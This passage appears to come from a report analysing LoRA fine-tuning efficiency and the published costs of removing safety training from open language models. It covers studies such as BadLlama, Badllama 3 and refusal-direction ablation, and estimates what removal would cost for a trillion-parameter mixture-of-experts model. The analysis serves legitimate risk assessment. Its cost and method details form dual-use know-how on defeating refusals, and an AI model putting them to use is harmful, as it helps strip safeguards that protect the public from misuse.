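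Reducing the arithmetic may not make training faster. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) timed LoRA and full fine-tuning on a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Each training step took almost the same time with both methods, although full fine-tuning does 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token. Their setup split even a 0.6-billion-parameter model across all eight processors and used only a small fraction of the available computing power, so a setup better matched to model size might show a larger difference.

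Very small adapters save storage. Wu and colleagues' instruction-following adapter takes up less than a megabyte, so a company could keep thousands like it for different customers. An adapter this small is also easy to share, though the recipient still needs the full model to use it.

### Where very small adapters run out of capacity

Some tasks need very few trained parameters. On GLUE, LoReFT came within half a point of LoRA while training about 19,000 parameters for RoBERTa-base. That count excludes a separate output layer, which Wu and colleagues also trained. For instruction following, the half-rank version trained about 130,000 parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still treats rank-4 LoReFT as a competitive baseline on AxBench, a test of methods for steering a model's behaviour. It compares LoReFT with steering vectors, which add a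 fixed direction to the activations and need only about d trained parameters, where d is the dimension of the activations.

Other researchers have reduced the number of parameters LoRA trains. VeRA freezes two random matrices, shares them between layers, and trains only scaling factors. For the 8,192-by-8,192 matrix in the earlier example, VeRA trains 8,208 numbers at rank 16, compared with LoRA's 262,144. LoRA-XS freezes the two thin matrices and trains a small square one between them, which has 256 entries at rank 16. TinyLoRA, from 2026, is a more recent attempt to make the adapter very small.

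Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, tested such adapters on a harder task. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a million-token mixture of school mathematics, instructions in Hausa, and translation between Czech and English. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Standard LoRA reached 4.8 on the training mixture, while VeRA, TinyLoRA and a third small method, SVF, reached between 9.7 and 11.5.

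The small adapters did preserve more of the model's existing knowledge. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 13, compared with 19.6 for LoRA, but Sawada and Goyal attribute this to how little of the new material the adapters learned. LoRA-XS learned the mixture about as well as LoRA. However, it ran at rank 896, where each of its square matrices has about 800,000 entries, so we can infer little from this result about LoRA-XS at small sizes.

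This fits Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that an adapter falls behind when the data contain more information than it can store. An adapter needs little capacity to learn one narrow skill but much more to learn three unrelated ones. If refusals are a thin wrapper over a model's other abilities, a very small adapter might have enough capacity to change them.

A large adapter may not use all of its capacity. Sawada and Goyal measured effective rank, which counts how many directions a change to the weights is spread across. Standard LoRA at rank 896 had an effective rank of 361, and the fraction of the rank in use fell as they raised the rank.

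O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten, which trains and runs models for customers, found that the benefit of a higher rank levels off much sooner on ordinary business tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two customer datasets. They measured the average prediction error in nats. A difference of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% more or less probability.

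Compared with rank 64, the error was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher at rank 8 and less than 0.003 nats higher at rank 32. Doubling the rank to 128 reduced the error by less than 0.001 nats in three of the four cases and slightly increased it in the fourth, so all the differences are tiny. O'Neill and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout and didn't test how well these particular models did the customers' tasks, so the best rank could be somewhat different in practice. In a related experiment, tripling the number of fresh training examples reduced the error by 8% to 20%.

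Training can be cheap without tiny adapters. Tina, a 2025 project, used ordinary low-rank adapters to improve a small model's reasoning, and its developers put the cost of reproducing their best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) at $9. At $2 an hour, that would pay for four and a half hours on one processor. The $9 excludes the failed and weaker attempts along the way.

### Whether newer adapters beat plain LoRA

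Researchers have published dozens of LoRA variants since 2021, usually reporting better results than the original. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them with a single codebase, in more than 3,000 runs on language and image tasks. The variants change how the adapter uses its rank, how training updates it, what values it starts with, or how several adapters work together.

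He and colleagues first varied several settings and found that the learning rate mattered most and that the best rate differed between variants. In the main experiments, they therefore tried a range of learning rates for each method and kept the other settings mostly fixed. For mathematics, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

On the math test GSM8K, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1 at the lowest learning rate, and plain LoRA scored 52.8. Testing only at that rate could have made LoRA-GA look 11 points better. When each method used its best learning rate, the top variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59 and plain LoRA scored 75.51, a difference of about one of the test's 1,319 questions. On a programming test, only two variants beat plain LoRA, both by small margins.

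He and colleagues conclude that earlier papers often underestimated LoRA because they compared methods at a single group of settings. Alderete and colleagues' much smaller experiment is consistent with this, since careful tuning removed most of LoRA's disadvantage against full fine-tuning. He and colleagues' main runs used one random seed and rank 8, so they can't rule out a small real advantage for some LoRA variant, or a larger one at higher ranks. Their study also didn't test ReFT, which is not a variant of LoRA. Their conclusion is still a reason to be cautious about ReFT's lead on commonsense questions, because the LoRA scores in that comparison came from other papers, though Wu and colleagues say they used tuned scores where they could.

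None of the variants used less time or memory than plain LoRA in He and colleagues' measurements. Plain LoRA took 4 hours 42 minutes on one H200 and used 30 GB of memory. DoRA, a variant that separates the size of a weight change from its direction, needed 75% more memory. LoRAMoE, which combines several adapters, took more than 36 hours.

He and colleagues also write that LoRA adds FLOPs to training. This is true of the forward pass, but at the ranks people normally use, LoRA saves more FLOPs than it adds by not computing gradients for the frozen weights.

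### How much of this is algorithmic progress

Measuring algorithmic progress strictly would mean fixing a score and counting the FLOPs each method needs to reach it. These papers mostly fix the amount of training data and compare final scores, or they count trained parameters. Still, a variant that trains on the same examples, takes at least as long and ends with the same score probably hasn't reduced the computation. On that evidence, the clearest saving in arithmetic per token is still the one-third that LoRA introduced in 2021.

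Short training runs could be an exception. He and colleagues found that differences between methods shrink as training updates increase, so a variant that learns faster at the start might reach a modest target sooner. One such variant, LoRA-GA, begins with gradients about 100 times larger than plain LoRA's. When He and colleagues used very large batches, which leave fewer updates, plain LoRA's score dropped from 72.7 to 65.3 while LoRA-GA's held up. But in that test they kept the learning rate below plain LoRA's best value, so retuning LoRA might have removed the difference.

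Knowing which settings work can also reduce the computation needed to fine-tune a model successfully, because people need fewer attempts. O'Neill and colleagues found that one learning rate worked for LoRA on models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the loss was less than 0.01 nats higher than when they tuned the rate for each case separately. An experimenter who would otherwise have tried eight learning rates could then do one run, which saves far more computation than replacing LoRA with ReFT. The same rate may not work everywhere, since He and colleagues used a different rank and scaling, and their best rate for plain LoRA was ten times lower.

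Methods that make pretraining more efficient don't necessarily do the same for fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that Muon, a newer method for calculating weight updates, makes pretraining about twice as compute-efficient as it is with AdamW, the standard method. When they used Muon for full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered the prediction error by at most 0.012 nats, and the model did no better on the customers' tasks. They tested only one model and didn't try Muon with LoRA, but their experiment gives no sign that Muon halves the compute needed for fine-tuning as it does for pretraining.

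## What removal has been reported to cost from 2023 to 2026

Several teams have removed a model's safety training and published what it cost, usually to warn developers. The best-known figures come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and its collaborators. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported a cost of less than $200 per model for Meta's Llama 2-Chat family, whose largest model has 70 billion parameters. Soon afterwards, *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) also reported a cost of less than $200 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

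By July 2024 the reported costs were far lower. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reported that removing the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took five minutes on one A100 and cost under $0.50, and that the 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50. Volkov added that newer methods were 3 to 5 times faster. Some methods now need no training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported one that worked on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

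*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports a cost of under $245 for removal on closed models through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. *Token Buncher* (2025) is mainly about a defence, but it also gives hardware times for its own test attacks and for those in five earlier papers.

| Date | Model | Hardware time | Price | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
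| October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion parameters (Lermen and colleagues) | not given | under $200 | Making the training examples and renting one processor |
| November 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 13 billion (Gade and colleagues) | at most 133 GPU-hours, from the price | under $200 | Training, at $1.50 per GPU-hour |
| November 2023 | GPT-4, closed (*Removing RLHF Protections*) | not given | under $245 | Making and checking examples, plus an estimate for training |
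| July 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion (Volkov) | 5 minutes | under $0.50 | Renting one processor |
| July 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion (Volkov) | 45 minutes | under $2.50 | Renting one processor |
| July 2024 | Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion, newer methods (Volkov) | 1 and 30 minutes | not given | Time on one processor |
| August 2025 | Three models, 3 to 8 billion (*Token Buncher*) | 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours | not given | Full fine-tuning |
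| Before August 2025 | Models in five earlier papers (*Token Buncher*) | 0.38 to 1.08 GPU-hours | not given | LoRA or full fine-tuning |

All of these amounts are tiny next to what the models cost to make. Gade and colleagues put the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 368,640 GPU-hours, or about $553,000 at $1.50 an hour. That is nearly 2,800 times their upper limit on the cost of removing its refusals. Removal can also be much quicker than the safety training it undoes. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that safety training a model took about ten hours on eight processors, while undoing it took about three minutes. If both jobs used all eight processors, the training took 80 GPU-hours and the removal took 0.4.

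The table can't show whether the cost of removing safety training from a given model fell. Only the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat appears in two of the priced studies. Lermen's and Gade's teams both tested it in late 2023, and both reported a cost of "under $200". Volkov then tested Llama 3 instead. The table also doesn't give the 2026 cost for frontier models, because its largest model has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

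### What the prices include

Every dollar figure in the table is an upper limit, so "under $200" could mean $190 or $20. Lermen and colleagues gave a single upper limit for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, although the largest needs about ten times as much computation per token as the smallest.

Volkov's upper limits on cost are lower, but they are also loose. Removal took 5 minutes and under $0.50 for the smaller model, and 45 minutes and under $2.50 for the larger one. Those limits allow for rents of up to $6 and $3.33 an hour, respectively. At $2 an hour, the two jobs would cost $0.17 and $1.50. The limit for the larger model is 5 times the limit for the smaller one, but the job took 9 times as long.

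The prices also cover different things. Lermen and colleagues' $200 covered both training examples and the processor, according to a later version of their paper. Volkov's $2.50 covers only the processor, and he reused examples from the earlier Palisade projects. So part of the 80-fold drop in the ceiling for a 70-billion-parameter model, from $200 to $2.50 in nine months, came from excluding the cost of training examples.

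Making and checking the training examples can be most of the cost. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, training GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, cost $2.10, about 1% of a total of roughly $184. Making and checking the examples accounted for the rest. For GPT-4, the paper estimates training at $63.18, about a quarter of the total. OpenAI didn't yet offer fine-tuning for GPT-4, so this estimate is the GPT-3.5 price multiplied by 30, the ratio between the two models' prices for generating text. Lermen and colleagues don't say how much of their $200 went on examples and how much on renting hardware. If most of it went on examples, the hardware bill for a 70-billion-parameter model was already low in 2023.

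The $245 includes an estimated $135 for labour, which is what writing the prompts would cost if student assistants earned $17 an hour. The Palisade prices leave out the researchers' time, though one engineer did most of the Llama 2 work, according to a forum post about it, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*.

Hardware time is hard to compare across processors because they differ in speed and price. Volkov repeated the 8-billion-parameter job on a T4, an older, slower processor that Google provides free of charge. The job took 30 minutes instead of five, so it used six times as many GPU-hours but cost nothing.

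### What counted as success

The Palisade papers come fairly close to matching one another on refusals and retained ability, but they measured both differently.

Gade and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues both used AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, and counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases. The 13-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 2%, and the altered 70-billion-parameter model refused about 1% of the instructions. Because a phrase search misses answers that avoid the question in other words, Gade and colleagues also hired people to read the answers to a second set of prompts. Volkov used a different list, HarmBench, and used a classifier to determine whether the model attempted each request. With ordinary LoRA on 4-bit weights, his 8-billion-parameter model attempted 86% to 97% of the requests in every category except copyright. He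 warns that the measure counts attempts, so a model could score well while writing gibberish.

The choice of measure can change the results a good deal even when the model is unchanged. In the first version of their paper, Lermen and colleagues reported that the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat refused 79% of 783 harmful prompts. In the later version, they reported 95% for the same model and the same number of prompts.

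The measured loss of ability depends on the test too. Lermen and colleagues' largest model scored 0.62 on MMLU before removal and 0.63 after. Volkov's 8-billion-parameter model was tested on shortened versions of MMLU and GSM8K, a school mathematics test. It kept 99% of its MMLU score but only 89% of its GSM8K score (67.6, down from 76.0). If a model has to keep 90% of its ability (κ = 0.9), this run passes on MMLU and narrowly fails on GSM8K. The shortened tests estimate a full score from a few questions, so a miss that narrow could be noise.

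### Hundreds of hours, tens of hours, minutes

Besides reporting his own prices, Volkov claims that better algorithms cut the GPU time needed to remove safety training from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. If this trend were real, it would matter a lot to anyone deciding whether to release a model. An appendix to his paper explains where the figures come from.

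The figure for 2022 is not a measurement of removal. It comes from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, took a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fresh from pretraining and fine-tuned it on 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The run took 3 hours on eight A100s, or 24 GPU-hours, and cost less than $100. The original model had no refusals for them to remove. Volkov then scaled the time up to a model with 65 billion parameters:

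24 × 65 ÷ 7 ≈ 223 GPU-hours

Nobody ran the job that the "hundreds of hours" figure describes. The date is also wrong, because Taori and colleagues published Alpaca in March 2023.

The choice of Alpaca is partly defensible. A pretrained model that is taught to follow instructions but not to refuse may also answer harmful requests. Lermen and colleagues mention that other people had released versions of Llama 2 made this way, and that these complied with the large majority of the harmful prompts they tried. On this reading, Alpaca's cost represents the cost of getting an unrestricted assistant by the method available at the time.

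The reported hardware time for training assistants from pretrained models follows a very different trend. *Token Buncher* lists three such projects, and the one that used the least, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, took 500 GPU-hours on newer processors than Alpaca's. That is about twenty times Alpaca's 24 GPU-hours, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the later teams were trying to build much better assistants and used far more examples.

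Alpaca was also an unoptimised run, and Taori and colleagues say they could have made it cheaper. The code repository *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) appeared a day later and reproduced the result more cheaply, using low-rank adapters and under five hours on one consumer graphics card. If Volkov had scaled up this run in the same way, his first figure would have been about 46 GPU-hours. Both his figures would then have been in the tens, and the fall from 2022 to 2023 would have disappeared.

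The "tens of hours" for 2023 does refer to removing safety training, in Gade and colleagues' work on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but Volkov cites private communication for it. Gade and colleagues' published paper gives only the price and the hourly rent, which allow anything up to 133 hours. In a summary for a course project, Volkov describes the same job as "tens of GPU-hours and $200". At $1.50 an hour, tens of hours would cost between $15 and $150, so either the real bill was some way below $200 or it included something besides training.

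Gade and colleagues write that they stayed under $200 even without parameter-efficient fine-tuning, but Volkov says their run used a quantized low-rank adapter (LoRA). If Volkov is right, his 2023 and 2024 figures both come from runs that used LoRA, so LoRA can't explain any of the fall in cost between them.

Volkov measured and published only the 2024 figure himself. The three figures come from three different models. Volkov says he is comparing models that score about as well on MMLU as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is why he scaled Alpaca up to 65 billion parameters. His trend therefore tracks the cost for models with similar MMLU scores, rather than for one fixed model or for frontier models. It resembles the falling price of model C in the earlier invented example, where a small new model matches an old large one.

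The 2023 model doesn't really fit even that description. Volkov's target is a score of about 68. Lermen and colleagues measured the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat at 62, so the 13-billion-parameter version probably scored well below the target.

### Where a 2,700-fold fall comes from

Taken at face value, the fall from 223 GPU-hours to five minutes is a factor of about 2,700. Since both figures are hours on an A100, faster chips explain none of it. The rest splits up along the lines of the earlier formula for the computing bill:

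| Cause | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller model, 8 billion parameters instead of 65 billion | 8 |
| LoRA's saving in arithmetic per token | at most 1.5 |
| Everything else | about 220 |
| Whole fall | about 2,700 |

The smaller model helps anyone who needs only that level of ability, but it came from better pretraining and does not help someone who wants to alter the old 65-billion-parameter model. LoRA accounts for only the one-third saving.

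The remaining factor of 220 has several causes that the published figures don't let us separate. Volkov used several times fewer examples than Taori and colleagues, which reduces the arithmetic. He also used faster software, and he credits one technique, which moves data around the processor's memory more efficiently, with cutting training time by a factor of 8. That saves money, but it isn't algorithmic progress because the processor still does essentially the same arithmetic.

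Much of the 220 is probably waste in the Alpaca run. At 40% of an A100's peak speed, 24 GPU-hours come to about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 42 billion FLOP per token, so the run could have processed 257 million tokens, or nearly 5,000 for each of its 52,000 examples. Alpaca's examples are short questions and answers, and even several passes through them would use far fewer tokens. The processors must have spent most of those 24 hours well below 40% of their peak. *Alpaca-LoRA* supports this, because it cut the hours by a factor of almost 5 on a slower card, and LoRA's savings in arithmetic explain a factor of only 1.5.

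By the same calculation, an A100 running at 40% of peak does about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in Volkov's five minutes, less than an eighth of the arithmetic in the customer-support job described earlier. Removing refusals from an 8-billion-parameter model is cheap because it is a small fine-tuning job, and all such jobs are cheap.

Algorithmic progress in removal would account for about a 330-fold fall (1.5 × 220) if the whole factor of 220 came from needing fewer examples for the same result. It would account for at most a 1.5-fold fall if that factor came entirely from faster software and a wasteful starting point. Counting the FLOPs for each run would narrow this range. Volkov credits algorithmic advances with cutting FLOPs in the abstract, but reports only times in the paper and leaves a chart of FLOPs to a later version.

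The same question applies, on a smaller scale, to Volkov's faster methods. They cut the time for the 8-billion-parameter model from five minutes to one, a fivefold speedup, but the larger model's time fell only from 45 minutes to 30, a 1.5-fold speedup that is below the range of 3 to 5 he gives. One of the methods, representation fine-tuning, does almost the same arithmetic per token as LoRA, so training fewer parameters can't have produced a fivefold speedup. Volkov doesn't break the times down by method, so the speedup could come from fewer passes through the examples or from a method that skips training.

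### The fall from 2023 to 2024

Without Alpaca, the comparison covers less time but is more relevant, because safety training was removed at both ends. Gade and colleagues needed tens of GPU-hours for 13 billion parameters in late 2023, and Volkov needed five minutes for 8 billion in mid-2024. If "tens" means 10 to 99, GPU time fell by a factor of between 120 and about 1,200, or roughly 74 to 730 after adjusting for the smaller model.

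When Lermen and colleagues revised their paper in May 2024, they added Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. Volkov describes the Mixtral run as taking tens of minutes, so the group's hardware times had fallen before it worked with Llama 3.

However, a published cost is only an upper bound on the cost of removal, and these researchers had more practice each time. Gade and colleagues wanted to show that removal was cheap compared with pretraining. Since $200 was low enough to show this, they had little reason to look for the smallest run that would work. Volkov did, because his paper was about speed. Some of the drop in reported cost between the two papers must therefore come from this difference in goals, and a researcher trying to minimize the run in 2023 might have needed far fewer hours.

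The 2025 figures show how misleading such a series can be. *Token Buncher* reports 1.83 GPU-hours (110 minutes) for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200, which is faster than an A100. That is 22 times Volkov's five minutes a year earlier, but Volkov's method was still available, so removal had not become more expensive. *Token Buncher* used strong attacks to test a defence and had no need to keep their cost down. Gade and colleagues weren't trying to keep costs down either, so we should also discount some of the earlier fall.

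Of the five earlier papers in *Token Buncher*'s list, the three that used low-rank adapters (LoRA) took 0.38 to 0.43 GPU-hours each, and the two that used full fine-tuning took 0.67 and 1.08, on different processors. The LoRA runs took less hardware time even though they had about ten times as many training steps. *Token Buncher* attributes this to the small share of parameters that LoRA trains, but LoRA saves too little arithmetic for that to be the main reason. The steps were more likely just smaller. Full fine-tuning of a small model already took only about one GPU-hour, so although LoRA made the job possible on cheaper machines, it could not save much money.

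### Per run, per parameter and per active parameter

The comparisons so far have mostly been between models of similar size. When the sizes differ a lot, even whether the cost is rising or falling depends on what it is divided by.

How the reported costs compare depends on whether they are measured per run or per billion parameters. In 2023, Gade and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues both gave a ceiling of $200 per run, which is $15.38 per billion parameters for Gade's 13-billion-parameter model and $2.86 for Lermen's 70-billion-parameter model. In 2024, Volkov's ceiling per run was five times as high for the larger of two models, but its ceiling per billion parameters was lower, at 3.6 cents compared with 6.3 cents for the smaller model.

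From 2023 to 2024, the price per parameter fell, at least for Llama models with 70 billion parameters. These models use every parameter for each token, so dividing the price by total parameters or by active parameters (those used for a given token) gives the same result. The 2026 models are harder to compare because many of the largest are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

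Suppose that in 2026 someone removes the refusals from a model with 1 trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active. The next table gives the price at which that job would match the ceilings for the 70-billion-parameter models of 2023 and 2024. Any lower price would mean that removal has become cheaper.

| What one divides by | Price that matches 2023 (under $200) | Price that matches 2024 (under $2.50) |
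| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (dollars per run) | $200 | $2.50 |
| Total parameters | $2,857 | $36 |
| Active parameters | $86 | $1.07 |

Any price between $86 and $2,857 is lower than in 2023 by at least one of these measures and higher by at least one other. At $100, for example, removal is cheaper per run and much cheaper per total parameter, but slightly more expensive per active parameter. At $1,000, it costs five times as much per run as in 2023, but just over a third as much per total parameter.

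The comparison with 2024 is just as unstable. Renting the seven processors needed to hold a trillion frozen weights in 4-bit form would cost $14 an hour at $2 each. If the job took 45 minutes, as Volkov's did, the rent would be $10.50, which is four times his ceiling per run and ten times his ceiling per active parameter, but less than a third of his ceiling per total parameter. The 45 minutes are an assumption, and training a model across seven processors is harder than training one on a single processor, so the actual cost could easily be higher.

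Dollars per run is what a misuser pays and is the right unit for the frontier cost. Dollars per active parameter tracks the methods themselves most closely, because the amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, but it is imperfect because the bill also includes the processors that hold the inactive ones. Dollars per total parameter makes sparse models look cheap to alter, because it also counts hundreds of billions of parameters that aren't used for any given token. A claim that removal has become ten times cheaper or more expensive since 2023 therefore means little unless the unit is given.

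## Costs that better adapters do not lower

Even if training an adapter cost nothing, someone who wanted to remove a model's refusals would still have to prepare examples, rent or own machines that can hold the model, and know how to use them. They would also have to check that the model still worked and pay to run it. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, training cost between $2 and $63, while the examples cost about $180.

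Examples are the easiest of these costs to reduce because people can reuse them, as Volkov did. Once one team has written and shared a set, the next team can use it with almost no extra work. Writing a set also takes about the same work whether the model has 8 billion parameters or 800 billion.

### Holding the model in memory

Memory is a bigger obstacle, and the amount needed has grown with the size of the models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* calls it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters and says Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months.

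K3 is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through the same large blocks of weights. A mixture of experts replaces most of these blocks with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical summary published with the weights, lists 896 experts, of which each token uses 16, plus two that every token uses. Each token uses only 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total. But the router chooses again for every token and at every layer, so the machine has to keep all the experts readily available. It could keep some of them in slower memory and fetch them when needed, but the processors would then be idle much of the time.

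The largest model priced in the previous section was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. K3 has 40 times as many parameters to store, but needs only about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token.

Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The download is larger partly because only the experts use the 4-bit format, while NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists the dense parts at 16 bits. Since Moonshot already ships the experts in 4 bits, the 1.56 terabytes already reflects the saving that QLoRA got from quantization.

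The next table shows how many processors it takes to hold K3. The minimum is the size of the download divided by the memory of one processor, rounded up. The rents are based on the November 2026 medians in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks the listed prices of 75 providers.

| Processor | Memory | Fewest that can hold K3 | Number used in practice | Rent per hour for that number |
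| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 | $125 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 | $74 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 | $128 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 | $75 |

The number of processors needed to run K3 depends on more than the size of its weights, because processors usually come in machines of eight and each one also needs room for its working data. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a widely used program for running language models, reports that K3 can barely fit on a machine with eight B300s and needs at least 16 if they are B200s. Hyperstack, a company that rents out processors, ran it on 32 H100s, which at its own prices comes to $64 an hour, about half what the median would suggest. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account of getting the model to run, the weights took up 102.75 GB of each processor's 141 GB.

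These numbers are for running K3. Fine-tuning it with a low-rank adapter takes somewhat more memory, so renting the hardware costs at least about $75 an hour at median prices. Volkov fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on a single A100, which rents for about $2 an hour.

Hardware rents have recently gone up, which raises this cost. Akash Network (2026) quotes the same index's August medians of $7.98 an hour for the B300 and $6.22 for the B200. By November these had risen to $9.32 and $7.99, while the H200 barely moved. Three months is a short period, and the index covers listed prices rather than negotiated contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also describes a market in which it is difficult even to find a large group of processors to rent.

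Newer processors do much more arithmetic per dollar but don't necessarily provide more memory per dollar. An 80 GB A100 at $2 an hour costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte-hour, and a B300 at the November median price costs 3.2 cents. So Epoch AI's estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.4 times a year doesn't apply to memory costs.

The frontier cost could still fall if developers released smaller models. Mistral Large 4, whose weights came out in October 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters with 52 billion active, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that all the examples in its documentation use eight processors. The download for K3's successor is the same size as K3's, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) by Spheron, another company that rents out processors. Open models did grow a great deal between 2023 and mid-2026, however. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts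 Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, from 2025, had 1.04 trillion parameters with 32.6 billion active, so K3 is about three times as large by both measures.

### When the rest of the bill outweighs the training

The customer-support job from the earlier examples gives a sense of proportion. It had 10 million tokens of training text. With a low-rank adapter on K3, the arithmetic is

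4 × (104 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 16 H200s finish the job in 11 minutes, for $13 in rent. A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need 27 times as much arithmetic, so the same job would cost about $360.

| Part of the bill | Model with 8 billion parameters, one H200 | Kimi K3, sixteen H200s |
| --- | --- | --- |
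| Training on 10 million tokens | $1 | $13 |
| Each hour of loading, testing or waiting | $4.61 | $74 |
| Keeping the model running for a month | $3,365 | $53,800 |

Hyperstack took eleven minutes to load K3 and get it answering requests, so starting the machines can cost about as much as this training run. Renting the sixteen processors for an eight-hour day while an engineer works out the settings costs $590. Training accounts for about 2% of that, so a new adapter that halved the training computation would save less than $7.

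Training accounts for most of the rent on a machine only when it takes up most of the rental time, as it does on large jobs. A billion tokens would keep the sixteen processors busy for 18 hours and cost about $1,350. But removing refusals has been a small job in the published cases. Volkov's five-minute run used less than an eighth of the arithmetic of the customer-support job on a model of the same size. If K3 needed as little text as that run, the training would cost under $2, but a larger model might need more examples or fewer.

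The $13 estimate is also optimistic. Training a mixture of experts across two machines may run well below 40% of peak speed, because the processors have to keep exchanging data. At 4% of peak speed, the job would take almost two hours and cost about $135. Avoiding the extra cost would require better software, and a smaller adapter would hardly help.

### Checking that the model still works

Checking that an altered model has kept its abilities takes more than one test, because fine-tuning can damage some abilities and spare others. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three mixture-of-experts models, with roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters, on mathematics and on sorting users' requests by intent. They then tested the models on MMLU-Pro, which measures general knowledge and reasoning, and on IFEval,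 which measures how well a model follows precise instructions.

The results depended heavily on how the adapter was attached. The average MMLU-Pro score dropped by 10.4 points in one arrangement and rose by 0.8 in another. One of the three models started at about 51, so a 10-point loss would be about a fifth of its score, twice the drop TamperBench allows. In a separate test of an existing method, the model got 84% on the sorting task it had trained for, but its IFEval score fell from about 34 to 18.

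The study used ordinary tasks, and removing refusals may do more or less damage than they did. But its results are a good reason to count testing as part of the cost, particularly for mixtures of experts, where Li and colleagues say developers still lack systematic guidance on using adapters.

Testing can be fairly cheap. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and K3 always reasons in writing before it answers. If it writes 2,000 tokens per question, the full test produces 24 million tokens. Most companies that host K3 charge $15 per million output tokens, according to Willison, so the test would cost $360, or 27 times as much as the training run. A random sample of 1,000 questions would cost $30. For a model that scores around 80%, the sampling error would be a little over one point, which is small enough to detect a 10% drop. But the tester has to pay again after each failed attempt, and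 longer tasks such as programming cost more per question.

Professional evaluators face limits too. The British and American government institutes that test AI models, UK AISI and CAISI, ran only a selection of their cyber tests on K3 before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes this to how the model was hosted, but does not specify whether its size was the problem. Someone misusing the model can skip formal tests and find out through use whether it is any good, so testing costs more for a researcher who wants to publish a removal cost than for someone who wants one answer from the model.

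### Skilled labour and ready-made models

Removing the guardrails from small models largely no longer requires skilled people. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story on WXXI News, quotes Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, who says the work used to require a senior data scientist. Software now automates it, and he says anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can do it.

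According to the same story, Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models altered by one method, up from about 600 in 2024. This method edits the weights directly, so better adapters can't explain its spread. The count leaves out models altered in other ways. It also probably includes many near-duplicates, since people often upload the same model in several sizes and formats, so the number of distinct models that have lost their safety training may not have grown tenfold. Still, the increase suggests that the work has become easy enough for many more people to do, or at least to publish.

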